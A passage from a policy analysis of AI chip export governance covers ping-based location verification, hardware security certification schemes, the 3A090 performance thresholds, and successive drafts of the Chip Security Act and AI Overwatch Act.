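Round-trip reply times vary by 1 millisecond for vendor A's chips and 10 milliseconds for vendor B's. At a signal speed of 200 km per millisecond, vendor A's chips could be moved 100 km without detection, and vendor B's 1,000 km. Both vendors sell chips to a data centre in Bangkok, a little over 800 km from the nearest point in China. Both sets of chips pass the location check, and both vendors report them as verified in Thailand, but only vendor A's result rules out China. In Singapore, either vendor's result would rule out China, because Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. Using the more cautious signal speed of 300 km per millisecond raises the undetectable distances to 150 km and 1,500 km, but changes neither conclusion.

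Keeping only the fastest of many replies doesn't help if the fastest possible time is uncertain, for example because signing takes longer on some firmware versions than on others.

Much of the variation may come from outside the chip. Replies usually pass through the server's operating system, drivers and network card before they reach the internet, so the same chip could perform like vendor A's in one server and vendor B's in another. Rajaraman and colleagues, engineers at Texas A&M University, propose bypassing the server by putting a 5G radio in the chip's package. In their simulations, honest replies varied by 2.60 milliseconds on a low-delay 5G service and by about 39 milliseconds on an ordinary one. By the formula, those differences would hide distances of about 260 km and 3,900 km. The simulations had one chip per cell and no other traffic, so replies might vary more in a busy data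 centre.

A distance is also hard to interpret without the rate of false rejections. Rajaraman and colleagues set T so that one honest reply in 1,000 fails. A vendor could advertise a shorter distance by letting one in 100 fail, which may be tolerable for a warning system but not for a licence that stops the chip. Their design suspends a chip only until its next successful check, and flags it as suspicious after nine failures in 1,000 checks. If failures are independent, an honest chip would be flagged by chance in about one in a million windows of 1,000 checks. Network congestion tends to cause failures in clusters, so honest chips would probably be flagged more often than that.

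### How certification schemes measure resistance

Five existing schemes could test parts of this.

| Scheme | Who tests | What the result means | Usual time | After a firmware update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | An accredited laboratory, whose report the US and Canadian governments review | Levels 1 to 4, from correct cryptography to an active response to tampering | One to two and a half years | The vendor must submit the new version |
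| Common Criteria | A licensed laboratory, overseen by a national scheme | Seven levels for depth of examination, and five grades for resistance to attack | Often a year or more | Short review of minor changes, new evaluation for major ones |
| EUCC | An accredited laboratory and an EU-recognised certification body | "Substantial" or "high", based on the Common Criteria resistance grades | Similar to Common Criteria | As above, but evaluators can approve a patching process in advance |
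| SESIP | A licensed laboratory, with much self-assessment at Level 1 | Levels 1 to 5, up to resistance against highly capable attackers | Often a few months | Review of the changes |
| OCP SAFE | An approved security firm | No pass mark; three scopes, the widest of which includes physical attacks | Depends on the scope | Review of the changes |

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic products, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) heads the programme that validates products against it. Lawlor (2025), in slides from the testing laboratory Lightship Security, put the whole process at 13 to 15 months for Level 1. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* gives 18 to 30 months for hardware security modules, which are devices built mainly to guard keys.

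Level 2 requires a product to show evidence of tampering. This helps a bank that inspects its own equipment, but nobody would report a broken seal in a smuggler's warehouse. Level 3 adds stronger barriers around the keys, and Level 4 requires the device to detect a wide range of physical attacks and erase its secrets. Petrie and Aarne counted only four Level 4 devices on sale in early 2025, none of them an accelerator.

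Each certificate covers a defined boundary, which may be smaller than the product. Thales TCT's *FIPS 140 Certifications* gives the example of a server in which only an internal card is validated. The certificate also names a version. A firmware update doesn't cancel the old certificate, but a chip running the new version is no longer the product the laboratory tested.

Common Criteria, an international standard, measures resistance more directly. Evaluators score each successful attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needed. The total places the product in one of five grades, so two very different chips can receive comparable results. The better-known "EAL" levels mostly describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* records an EAL4+ certificate for Nvidia's automotive software.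 The plus refers to a procedure for fixing reported flaws and does not raise the resistance grade above that of plain EAL4.

The European Union's version, EUCC, counts the two lowest grades as "substantial" and the other three as "high". A rule that required only "high" would therefore not distinguish a grade 3 chip from a grade 5 chip. SESIP, a lighter scheme for connected devices, lets a vendor reuse a component's certificate, which would suit several accelerators built around the same security block.

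SAFE is quicker to adapt to new firmware, but its results are harder to compare. Microsoft and Google set it up with the Open Compute Project in 2023 so that cloud companies could share firmware reviews (Bryankel, 2023, *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*). *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the process from the reviewer's side. The vendor decides whether to publish the short report, but must publish it to claim an endorsement. A reviewer can refuse to issue a report if the vendor withheld information. A published review therefore doesn't mean that the product met any particular standard.

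### Which accelerators have certificates

Nvidia's H100 has FIPS 140-3 certificate 5446, at Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia obtain it. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* lists the chip as under test from 22 February 2024. In atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, certificates with neighbouring numbers are dated 28 July and 5 August 2026, so the process took about 29 months. By then Nvidia had two newer generations, and Fleet Intelligence checks signed evidence only from those two.

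According to Bryankel, AMD prototyped a published SAFE audit of its Instinct MI300X in 2023. This makes AMD more open than most vendors, but the audit isn't a certificate and provides little evidence about security against an attacker who owns the chip.

Other accelerators may be in testing or under review. In late November 2026, no TPU, Trainium, Instinct, Gaudi, Maia or wafer-scale processor appeared on NIST's *IUT List*, which covers products in laboratory testing, or its *Modules In Process List*, which covers those under government review. But listing is voluntary, and ten entries across the two lists were hidden. A security module for Nvidia's Vera, the processor that accompanies its Rubin accelerators, was under review until at least 6 November, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. It was missing from the list on 23 November, possibly because it had passed or because Nvidia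 had chosen not to display it.

Google and Amazon have submitted other hardware for certification. Google has encryption engines in testing. According to sec-certs, a security engine for Amazon's Nitro cards, which handle networking and storage in its servers, reached the final stage in June 2026 after more than a year. Companies that design chips for their own use will evidently go through certification when they have a commercial reason.

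### What a common profile would contain

A protection profile is a shared list of threats and required defences for one type of product. Common Criteria laboratories already use such profiles for security modules and for the smart tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours. A profile for accelerators would have to make the unusual assumption that the attacker may own the chip, have unlimited time with it and be willing to destroy a few copies.

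The nearest existing list is the Open Compute Project's S.O.L.I.D. requirements. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, they include a dedicated root of trust and secure firmware updates, and a SAFE reviewer can check a product against them. The table outlines what a governance profile could add.

| Threat | Required defence | What the laboratory would report |
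|---|---|---|
| The owner extracts the identity key | A separate key in each chip, which software cannot read | Resistance grade, and the cost of attacking each further chip |
| The owner reinstalls flawed firmware | A version counter that the owner cannot reset or disable | Whether any older version would run |
| A relay hides a move | Signing on the accelerator itself, with a short route to the network | Hidden distance at a fixed rate of false rejections |
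| The owner falsifies a meter | Protected counters that survive a power cut | Error against workloads of known size |
| The vendor misuses its signing key | A second signature from an independent body | Who can approve firmware, and how |
| Somebody reuses a scrapped chip's identity | Prompt cancellation | Time from notice to cancellation |

The first three rows, plus cancellation, would be enough to catch diverted exports. Limiting frontier training would require all six, because the company being limited may also be the vendor. In an international agreement, each side would probably want its own laboratory to do the testing.

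The profile should also limit false alarms. Nvidia's H100-generation chips can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working. This repair changes the chip's measurements, and Nvidia has warned customers that some older drivers then wrongly report that the chip has failed attestation. If a licence depended on that check, an honest owner would lose the use of a working chip.

### Chips that are hard to test the same way

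A wafer-scale processor is made from a whole wafer, so if it has a single root of trust, extracting one key gives an attacker as much silicon as dozens of ordinary chips. The required resistance to attack should therefore rise with the computing power each key protects. Testing these processors is also expensive, because every sample the laboratory destroys is an entire wafer. The laboratory could first attack the security block on a small test chip, then use a complete processor only to check how the block connects to the rest.

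Heat complicates any protective enclosure. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and a wafer-sized chip gives off far more. Petrie and Aarne note that a larger enclosure around a tray or rack is easier to design but more likely to need opening for repairs, and that one breach exposes everything inside. Spare chips would reduce the need for repairs in Nvidia's racks but would help less with Google's TPUs, which pass data across a grid that a single failed chip can disrupt.

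When a chip's owner also designed it, the laboratory can test the hardware properly and still learn little about how the owner uses it. A certificate for a Google TPU, or a meter on one, would provide little assurance unless somebody outside Google also controlled which firmware the chip ran.

Frequent firmware revisions are a problem for every vendor because a 29-month evaluation cannot keep up with several releases a year. A strict rule would make owners choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. It makes sense to split the work between a laboratory, which would test the permanent parts once under Common Criteria, including the boot code and key storage, and a SAFE reviewer, who would examine the changes in each firmware release. Vendors could release urgent patches immediately, with the review to follow within a fixed period.

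### What a laboratory cannot show

A good test result means one laboratory failed to break the product with the time, money and methods it had. Academic researchers have published physical attacks that defeated attestation on commercial server hardware. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break even the best current enclosures, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

That cost matters more than whether an attack is possible. Let F be the cost of developing an attack, m the cost of applying it to each chip, and N the number of chips:

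cost per chip = F ÷ N + m

Suppose an attack has a fixed development cost, F, of $10 million, plus a cost m for each chip it is used on. A smuggler with 100 chips would spend $100,000 per chip on development alone, well above the price of a new Blackwell. With 2,400 chips, as in the reported Malaysian case, the development cost falls to about $4,200 per chip, and for a developer with 145,000 chips it is about $69. A defence that is adequate against small smugglers may therefore fail against a state or a frontier developer unless m is high. That requires the attacker to repeat difficult physical work on every chip.

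Laboratories are also poorly placed to catch a dishonest vendor. The vendor usually supplies the samples, and could build production chips differently or keep a secret copy of every identity key. Testing chips already in use would help reveal differences in production, provided the laboratory knew the chips were genuine. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors alleged that smugglers had fooled inspectors with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers. Asking each chip to sign a challenge would expose that kind of fake, but the check relies on keys the vendor issued, so it can't catch a dishonest vendor.

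## Which vendors the export-control definitions reach

A testing standard matters only for chips that some law covers, and the bills now before Congress use export controls to define which chips they cover. Those controls apply to chips above a set performance level, regardless of vendor, and nearly every leading data-centre accelerator exceeds it. The Chip Security Act would use the same level, but its duties would begin only when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad. It would therefore cover almost every vendor that exports, but not the chips that train frontier models inside the United States.

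### Classification 3A090 and its formulas

The US government gives each type of controlled product a code. 3A090 covers fast chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Some products containing these chips fall under other codes, for instance because they also encrypt data. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added a paragraph ending in ".z" to nine of those codes to cover these products. A vendor therefore can't avoid the chip controls by classifying a server as encryption equipment.

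Two numbers decide whether a chip belongs in 3A090:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates the Nvidia H200's total processing performance (TPP) as 15,832, which is its 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers multiplied by 16. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. The speed used is the theoretical peak, excluding any gain from skipping zeros (sparsity). The die area includes only logic with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in nearly all recent accelerators.

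BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the thresholds in full. They appear to still be in force, because the changes that Morrison Foerster highlights in the November 2026 rule concern destinations, remote customers and foundries.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
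| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a TPP of 4,992 and a density of about 6.04. Both main thresholds are just below those figures, which suggests that BIS set them to cover the A100 and anything better. The density test stops a vendor from avoiding the TPP threshold by splitting a large design into two smaller chips, because halving a chip halves its TPP but leaves its density unchanged.

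Whether the definitions cover a chip can also depend partly on how the vendor markets it. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if the vendor neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Above 4,800, 3A090 covers even gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,300. The exporter of such a card may be able to notify the government in advance instead of applying for a full licence, and BIS then asks for a data sheet showing whether the card is for data centres or consumers.

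A chip can be classified under 3A090 and still not need a licence for a particular destination. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that since January 2025 the regulations had required a licence to send 3A090.a chips anywhere. The Trump administration told officials not to enforce this, and in July 2026 BIS was still applying the older requirement, which covered listed countries and any company headquartered in China. The November rule formally restored the older list and added the five countries with a high diversion risk.

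### The case-by-case tier for China

Since January 2026, the US government has reviewed license applications to export some 3A090 chips to China case by case, where it previously presumed refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies this policy to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth (how quickly the processor can exchange data with its main memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

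The numbers fit those two products closely. AMD's published figure of 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second gives the MI325X a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1 per cent under the limit. AMD had launched the chip more than a year earlier, so the regulator evidently set the limit to fit it. A US tariff note from the same month, reproduced by GOMSA (2026), is narrower still. It applies to chips in two bands of TPP and memory bandwidth, one containing the H200 and the other the MI325X, so it can single out these products without naming them.

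The conditions also favour companies that sell chips. An applicant may export to China at most half the computing power, measured in TPP, that it has shipped to American customers in the same product. Amazon's Trainium2 is well under both performance limits, but Amazon mostly rents it out. If renting doesn't count as shipping, Amazon could export little or no Trainium2 to China.

The rule also requires an independent American laboratory to check a sample from every shipment. Nvidia and AMD therefore already face a common test of chip speed, but it doesn't cover how well the chips protect their keys.

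### Ten chips measured against the thresholds

The table uses the designers' published peak speeds. The Rubin figure comes from the server maker Gigabyte (2026), which lists preliminary totals for a rack of 72 chips.

| Chip | Trillions of operations a second × bits | TPP | In 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 × 8 | 140,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 × 16 | 15,832 | Yes, in the case-by-case tier |
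| Nvidia H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | No (density about 2.9) |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 × 16 | 20,900 | Yes, in the case-by-case tier |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 1,835 × 16 | 29,400 | Yes |
| Google seventh-generation TPU | 4,614 × 8 | 36,900 | Yes |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 × 16 | 10,700 | Yes |
| Cerebras WSE-3 wafer | at least 15,600 × 16 | at least 250,000 | Yes |
| FuriosaAI RNGD | 512 × 8 | 4,096 | Yes, through density (about 6.3) |
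| Tenstorrent Wormhole | 262 × 8 | 2,096 | No (density about 3.1) |

Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion operations a second for its wafer, but that figure probably includes a large gain from sparsity, which the formula excludes. The table uses an eighth of the advertised figure, which still puts the wafer at more than 50 times the threshold.

The two startup chips show how the density test works. FuriosaAI's RNGD, an inference chip, has a TPP below 4,800, but its area is only about 650 square millimetres, so its performance density is high enough for 3A090.a to cover it. Tenstorrent's Wormhole is about the same size but half as fast, and its density is just under the 3.2 that would bring it into 3A090.b.

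### What TPP misses

The H20, which Nvidia made for China, is the clearest case of a design placed just under a threshold. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 limit and about 15 per cent of the H100's, but it can read memory about a fifth faster than the H100. Memory speed usually limits how fast a language model generates text more than arithmetic does, so the H20 is much better at this work than its TPP suggests. In April 2025 the US government wrote directly to Nvidia to require a licence for the H20, which stopped that one chip without changing the general definition.

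Like Nvidia, other vendors have designed accelerators for China to fit the rules. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* reports that vendors had legally shipped over a million such accelerators, including AMD's MI308X and two versions of Intel's Gaudi. If all of them were as fast as an H20, a million would match the speed of roughly 150,000 H100s. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about that many H100s for 100 days, though connecting a million weak chips would waste much of their speed.

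3A090 does not limit how many chips below its thresholds one buyer can collect. The extra cost of using weaker chips may be modest. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that a training cluster of B30As, a weaker Blackwell chip intended for China, would cost about 20 per cent more than an equally powerful cluster of Nvidia's B300s. The B30A is far above the 3A090 thresholds, so the extra cost of using H20s would be larger.

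Wafers have the opposite distortion, because the formula adds up all the processing units on one integrated circuit and a Cerebras wafer is legally a single circuit. This doesn't affect whether 3A090 covers the wafer, but it matters for any duty that applies per chip, since one location check or one inspected serial number would cover as much computing power as 16 H100s. A limit on total TPP avoids the problem. For example, about 48 wafers would reach the 12 million TPP that triggers the November rule on remote access.

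TPP is also higher for some designs for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. The formula multiplies peak speed by the bit length of the numbers and takes the highest product. Gaudi 3 has the same peak speed on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so its TPP is nearly twice the H200's, although its 8-bit speed is slightly lower.

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, examined more than 900 AI chip products and found that 3A090 already covered some central processing units (CPUs), because designers were adding circuits for AI arithmetic. Three Tachyum processors and Tesla's D1 appeared to need a full licence for China, and 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared eligible for the simpler notification. CSET thinks BIS probably didn't intend this. Few CPU makers publish the speeds that the formula needs, and whoever applies it has to choose between a processor's normal clock rate and its temporary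 boost, so careful lawyers could classify the same chip differently.

### The scope clause of the Chip Security Act

The bill has kept its link to 3A090 through several drafts. The May 2025 version, in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), covered 3A090, 4A090, two of the .z codes and anything "substantially similar". Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a more recent text for the House defence bill in June. That text covers 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z, related .z codes and "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", but excludes CPUs, network switches and anything not designed or marketed for data centres. An RTX 4090 would therefore be outside the Act despite being in 3A090, as would the Tachyum processors.

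Read literally, the definition also includes high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, which is covered by a separate paragraph, 3A090.c. Makers of this memory would therefore be among the vendors exporting covered products. A location check on a memory stack makes little sense, so Commerce would presumably exclude it.

The duty applies whenever somebody exports a covered product, re-exports it or makes an "in-country transfer" of it, even without a sale. These terms come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export is a shipment out of the United States, and a re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, so it can happen without the chip moving.

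The clause covers chips according to their classification, regardless of whether the shipment needs a licence. A TPU sent to Ireland would be covered even if Google could send it there without a licence. By contrast, the 2025 bill's duty to report diversion fell only on people who had received a licence or other authorisation.

Huizenga's text doesn't specify who must secure the chip. Commerce would have to ask the public to help clarify which categories of people the requirement binds. These could include the designer, the exporter or the foreign operator. Foundries are exempt unless they also design the chips. Commerce could also require different mechanisms for different regions and parties, so the Act could bind every exporting vendor and still require much more of Nvidia's customers than of Google.

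The strength of the verification requirement has varied between drafts. The March 2026 version that Rehman quotes required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it only to the extent that it is consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself would write. The 2025 bill also directed Commerce to study ways of verifying a chip's workload, which might have led to metering. The June text no longer mentions workloads, but it still lets Commerce examine "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use.

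### Four cases

A TPU in one of Google's Iowa data centres is a 3A090 chip with nearly eight times the threshold TPP, but the duty doesn't arise because nobody has exported it. Under a separate clause in the June text, nothing in the section directs Commerce to apply its requirements to products in the United States. Google could therefore train Gemini on a million such chips without location checks or metering.

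If Google ships its own TPU to its data centre in Singapore, the duty applies even though Google still owns the chip. It also applies if the chip goes there directly from a factory in Taiwan, provided that US export law covers the shipment. However, Google might meet the requirement with paperwork, because the Act's acceptable mechanisms include periodic attestations (here meaning written statements by a company, not signed messages from a chip) that every chip is accounted for. An American company can give these if it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The Act thereby adopts the argument for relying on operators. If Google later sold the TPU to a Singaporean bank, the sale would be an in-country transfer, and Google's statement would no longer be enough because Google would no longer control the chip.

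A startup that sells its accelerator only to American customers has no duty under the Act, however fast the chip is, but it could still come under pressure to add a governance feature. A customer who wanted to move the chips to a data centre in Brazil would be exporting a covered product and would need some way to verify their location. On-site audits might be enough. The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require any location mechanism that would mean physical changes to the hardware, so a chip without a suitable root of trust might still be exportable. It would be less convenient to export than a rival's chip that could respond to pings, and buyers with foreign sites might take that into account.

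FuriosaAI's RNGD illustrates the hardest case, a chip designed abroad and made in Taiwan. Its performance puts it in 3A090.a, but a shipment from Taiwan to South Korea does not pass through the United States. The Act applies only if American technology used in the chip's design or manufacture brings it under US export law. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, a draft that Huizenga (2025) circulated in August, would have expressly allowed Commerce to extend its jurisdiction over foreign-made chips for this purpose. The June 2026 text omits that provision, and its waiver clause refers to foreign chips "not covered by the requirements of this section". Under that clause, Commerce could suspend the requirements for everyone, after notifying Congress, if there were enough of these chips to hurt American vendors, other export-control powers had failed to fix the problem, and Commerce found the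 requirements inconsistent with national security.

### The definition in the AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act is about which chips may go to China, so it requires licences and not governance features. Its definition is nevertheless the better model for a rule meant to cover every vendor. The original bill, introduced by Mast, Huizenga and colleagues (2025), in *AI OVERWATCH Act*, starts from 3A090 and 4A090 and then writes the thresholds into the statute itself. It also covers any data-centre chip that reaches one of three further limits:

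- DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second
- interconnect bandwidth, for exchanging data with other chips, of 1,100 gigabytes a second
- a combined total of 1,700 gigabytes a second

The H20 reads memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it is covered despite its low TPP. A vendor could no longer avoid the controls by removing arithmetic units and keeping fast memory. However, the bandwidth test counts DRAM but not memory built into the processor. Some startups rely on built-in memory for speed, and their chips could fall below every limit if their processing performance were low enough.

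Mast's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a separate amendment to the same defence bill, kept this definition, excluded CPUs and added a stricter category of "restricted" chips. These have a TPP of at least 21,000, or a density of at least 21 and a TPP of at least 1,600. Chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 are restricted at much lower levels, starting from a TPP of 4,800. Commerce would have to refuse every licence to send a restricted chip to a Chinese company. Of the chips in the table, Rubin, Gaudi 3, the TPU and the Cerebras wafer would be restricted. The H200 would narrowly avoid restriction, with a density of about 19.4.

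The two bills also differ in how easily their scope could change. The Chip Security Act's scope depends on 3A090, which BIS can rewrite without advance notice or public comment. If BIS raised the main threshold from 4,800 to 21,000 and adjusted the density test to match, the H200, the MI325X, Trainium2 and RNGD would drop out of 3A090. They would also leave the Act's scope, unless Commerce classed them as "substantially similar". Mast's text fixes the formulas as they stood on 1 January 2026. Commerce could change the thresholds only after a two-year wait, with a majority vote of an interagency committee and notice to Congress. That gives better protection against lobbying by a single vendor, but it would slow the response if designers found a new way around the thresholds.

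### Vendors bound without being named, and those left out

The Chip Security Act's definition would bind AMD, Intel and Cerebras on their exports, as well as Nvidia, the focus of most public debate. It would also bind Google and Amazon whenever they equip a foreign data centre with their own chips. Tesla's status is less clear. Its D1 chip trains AI models, but CSET groups it with CPUs, which the bill excludes unless they are "similar" to graphics processors. Whether the bill reached Tesla would therefore depend on how Commerce read that word. As other designers combine CPUs and accelerators in one package, they could also argue that the CPU exclusion covers their products.

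The definitions leave out companies for very different reasons. Huawei is beyond the rule's practical reach when it makes and sells its chips in China. Tenstorrent's Wormhole is too slow to be covered, which is reasonable unless a buyer acquires a great many. Designers of gaming cards are left out because of how they market them. These gaps do little harm to a rule against smuggling the best American chips.

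The Act would not be enough to limit frontier training, because it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. Amazon's New Carlisle campus already has enough Trainium2 chips for several runs the size of Grok 4's, and the Act would place no duty on those chips. A better performance threshold would not help, because they are already well above the present one. Congress could keep the definition of a covered chip but attach the duty to manufacturing, selling or operating one in the United States. This would bind the same designers for the chips they keep in the country as well as those they export.

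## Whether a mandate should set a result or a design

A performance-based mandate sets the result a feature must achieve and leaves the method to the vendor, while a design-prescriptive mandate names the mechanism every vendor must build. Successive drafts of the Chip Security Act have moved towards the performance-based form. That form suits location verification, as long as Commerce turns the result into measurable limits and has someone competent to check them. It suits metering less well, because a regulator has to add up readings from different vendors' chips. Licensing isn't ready for either kind of mandate.

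A performance-based rule might require weekly proof that an exported chip is not in China, while a design-prescriptive rule might require every chip to answer timed pings with a key held in its root of trust. A law can also combine the two approaches by setting a result and treating any vendor that follows a named standard as compliant, as the US wiretap-capability law CALEA does for telephone companies. A vendor may use another method but has to show that it works.

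### How the Act's wording changed

| Version | What a covered chip needs | Deadline after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | To be "outfitted with" mechanisms that "implement location verification" | 180 days |
| July 2025 draft | To be "secured by" such mechanisms | One year |
| August 2025 draft | A mechanism that "permits location verification" | One year |
| March 2026, committee version | A mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, as far as practicable | One year |
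| June 2026 amendment | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it | One year |

The May 2025 text, which AGORA reproduces, named no technique, and its definition of a mechanism already included physical security. But "outfitted with" suggests something built into the product, which hardly describes an inspector's visit. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a firmware update would be enough on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia could probably have complied. A designer whose chips had no protected signing key would have needed new silicon. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, so 180 days would have been far too short.

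A July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) removed most of that disadvantage. It accepted four kinds of mechanism: on-site audits, certifications by American companies that control their own chips, pings, and anything else Commerce finds good enough. A wafer-scale vendor could rely on audits, and Google could certify the TPUs in its own data centres abroad. The draft also made clear that it did not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a "hardware-based" location mechanism or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area.

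Huizenga's August draft replaced "implement" with "permits". Read literally, the new clause would let a vendor comply with a mechanism nobody ever used. The list of topics for Commerce to study also no longer included workload verification or ways to modify illegally acquired chips. Studying such modifications might have led to a remote lock.

The March 2026 version changed the required result from establishing where a chip was, as in earlier drafts, to establishing whether it had gone somewhere forbidden. This is easier to do when chips' reply times are imprecise. A check with 1,500 km of uncertainty can show that a chip in Singapore isn't in China, even though it can't confirm that the chip is in Singapore. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this version 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

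Huizenga's June text treats vendors differently according to the security they already have. The 2025 drafts stated that they did not direct Commerce to require "hardware-based" location mechanisms. The June text limits that disclaimer to mechanisms that need physical changes to the hardware, so Commerce could require pings signed with a key already in the chip. A vendor that left out the key would avoid that requirement, though its foreign customers would probably face audits instead. The June text also accepts attestations from any entity that Commerce considers reliable, which could include a European cloud company. The accompanying condition on continuous control of the chips still mentions only American companies, so Commerce would have to decide what to require of others.

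If the June text became law at the end of 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a report by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and issue a final rule by the end of that year. It would have about 60 days to turn the report into proposed regulations and about 95 to consider comments and finish the rule. Improved mechanisms could take much longer. Under the May 2025 text, Commerce had to require any such mechanisms within three years of enactment. Since March 2026 the limit has been four years, as Rehman points out, and "shall" has become "may".

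The March version also required companies to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was in order. The June version made this optional, saying that the final rule "may include" it. Those reports matter under a performance-based rule because they are how the regulator would learn that a vendor's chosen method doesn't work.

### CSET's four criteria

In autumn 2026 CSET, the Georgetown research centre, published a test that Commerce could apply, which requires a location verification method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the test, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* CSET applied the criteria to physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation covers GPS, pings and topology-based methods, which estimate a chip's position from the networks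 it connects to.

Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. CSET still advised BIS to begin by allowing any method that meets the criteria. This makes the test a performance standard, since a company that found a way to stop owners from faking GPS signals could resubmit GPS. In practice, vendors can currently choose only between inspections and pings, and those whose chips can't securely sign a reply to a ping can use only inspections.

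The criteria need numbers before anyone can enforce them. For accuracy, a regulator could fix the rate of false rejections and then require that

largest undetectable move < distance to the nearest destination of concern

A chip that could be moved 1,500 km without detection would fail in Singapore and need inspections there, because the June text counts every country under a US arms embargo as a destination of concern. These include Myanmar, whose southern tip is about 1,100 km from Singapore. If China were the only destination of concern, the chip would pass in Singapore but fail in Bangkok. Because Commerce may vary the mechanisms by region, the same chip could still rely on pings in countries farther from any destination of concern.

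The most useful measure of security is how much it costs a smuggler, per chip, to defeat the method. The June text requires Commerce to estimate the cost of defeating these methods at scale, but that assessment is due two years after enactment, a year after the final rule. Commerce would therefore be choosing methods before it had the estimate.

The Act's list is also less strict than CSET's. It accepts company attestations, while inventory tools, the nearest category in CSET's review, failed on security. Attestations are tolerable for TPUs in Google's own buildings, because Google is unlikely to smuggle them, but they would be a poor basis for trusting a small cloud firm in Jakarta.

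### The case for leaving the method open

Engineers interviewed by Semiconductor Engineering said that no single approach suits every chip or system. One Cerebras wafer has about as much computing power as 16 H100s, so inspections might be quite cheap for Cerebras and unworkable for a company with 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says audits can also cover data centres with no internet connection, where pings don't work for any chip.

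An open rule can also allow methods that don't exist yet. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising a chip by characteristics of its hardware instead of by a stored key, which an owner might extract. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small tests. A law that required stored keys would exclude this method until the law was amended, even if fingerprints turned out to be safer.

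However, the Act would adapt to new technology less well than its form suggests, because every version in the table limits the main requirement to techniques or technology "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. A vendor could adopt fingerprinting in 2029 if Commerce approved it, but Commerce could require it only through the slower process for improvements.

Leaving the method open also weakens the industry's objection about feasibility. Newsroom America lists inspections, company attestations and pings as the ways to comply, and calls pings the toughest. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandate "potentially infeasible". That may be true of pings, but companies have long inspected warehouses.

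Supporters disagree about who would choose the method. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for letting companies choose the one that suits them. Rehman reads the bill as leaving the choice to Commerce, and the June text mostly supports her, because it has Commerce identify the mechanisms it plans to propose. Commerce could propose only pings for most exports, in which case a performance-based law would produce a regulation that prescribes a design.

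### The weakest acceptable method

If vendors can choose their method, most will pick the cheapest one that passes, and smugglers will look for the vendor whose method is easiest to beat. How well a performance-based rule prevents diversion therefore depends heavily on the weakest method the regulator accepts.

Rehman's criticism of November 2026, that owners could prepare for "periodic" audits, concerns one such method. She contrasts these audits with nuclear inspections, where inspectors also make visits at random or at very short notice. The difference is large. If inspectors come at random times, k times a year on average, the chance that at least one visit falls within a period of t years is

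1 − e^(−kt)

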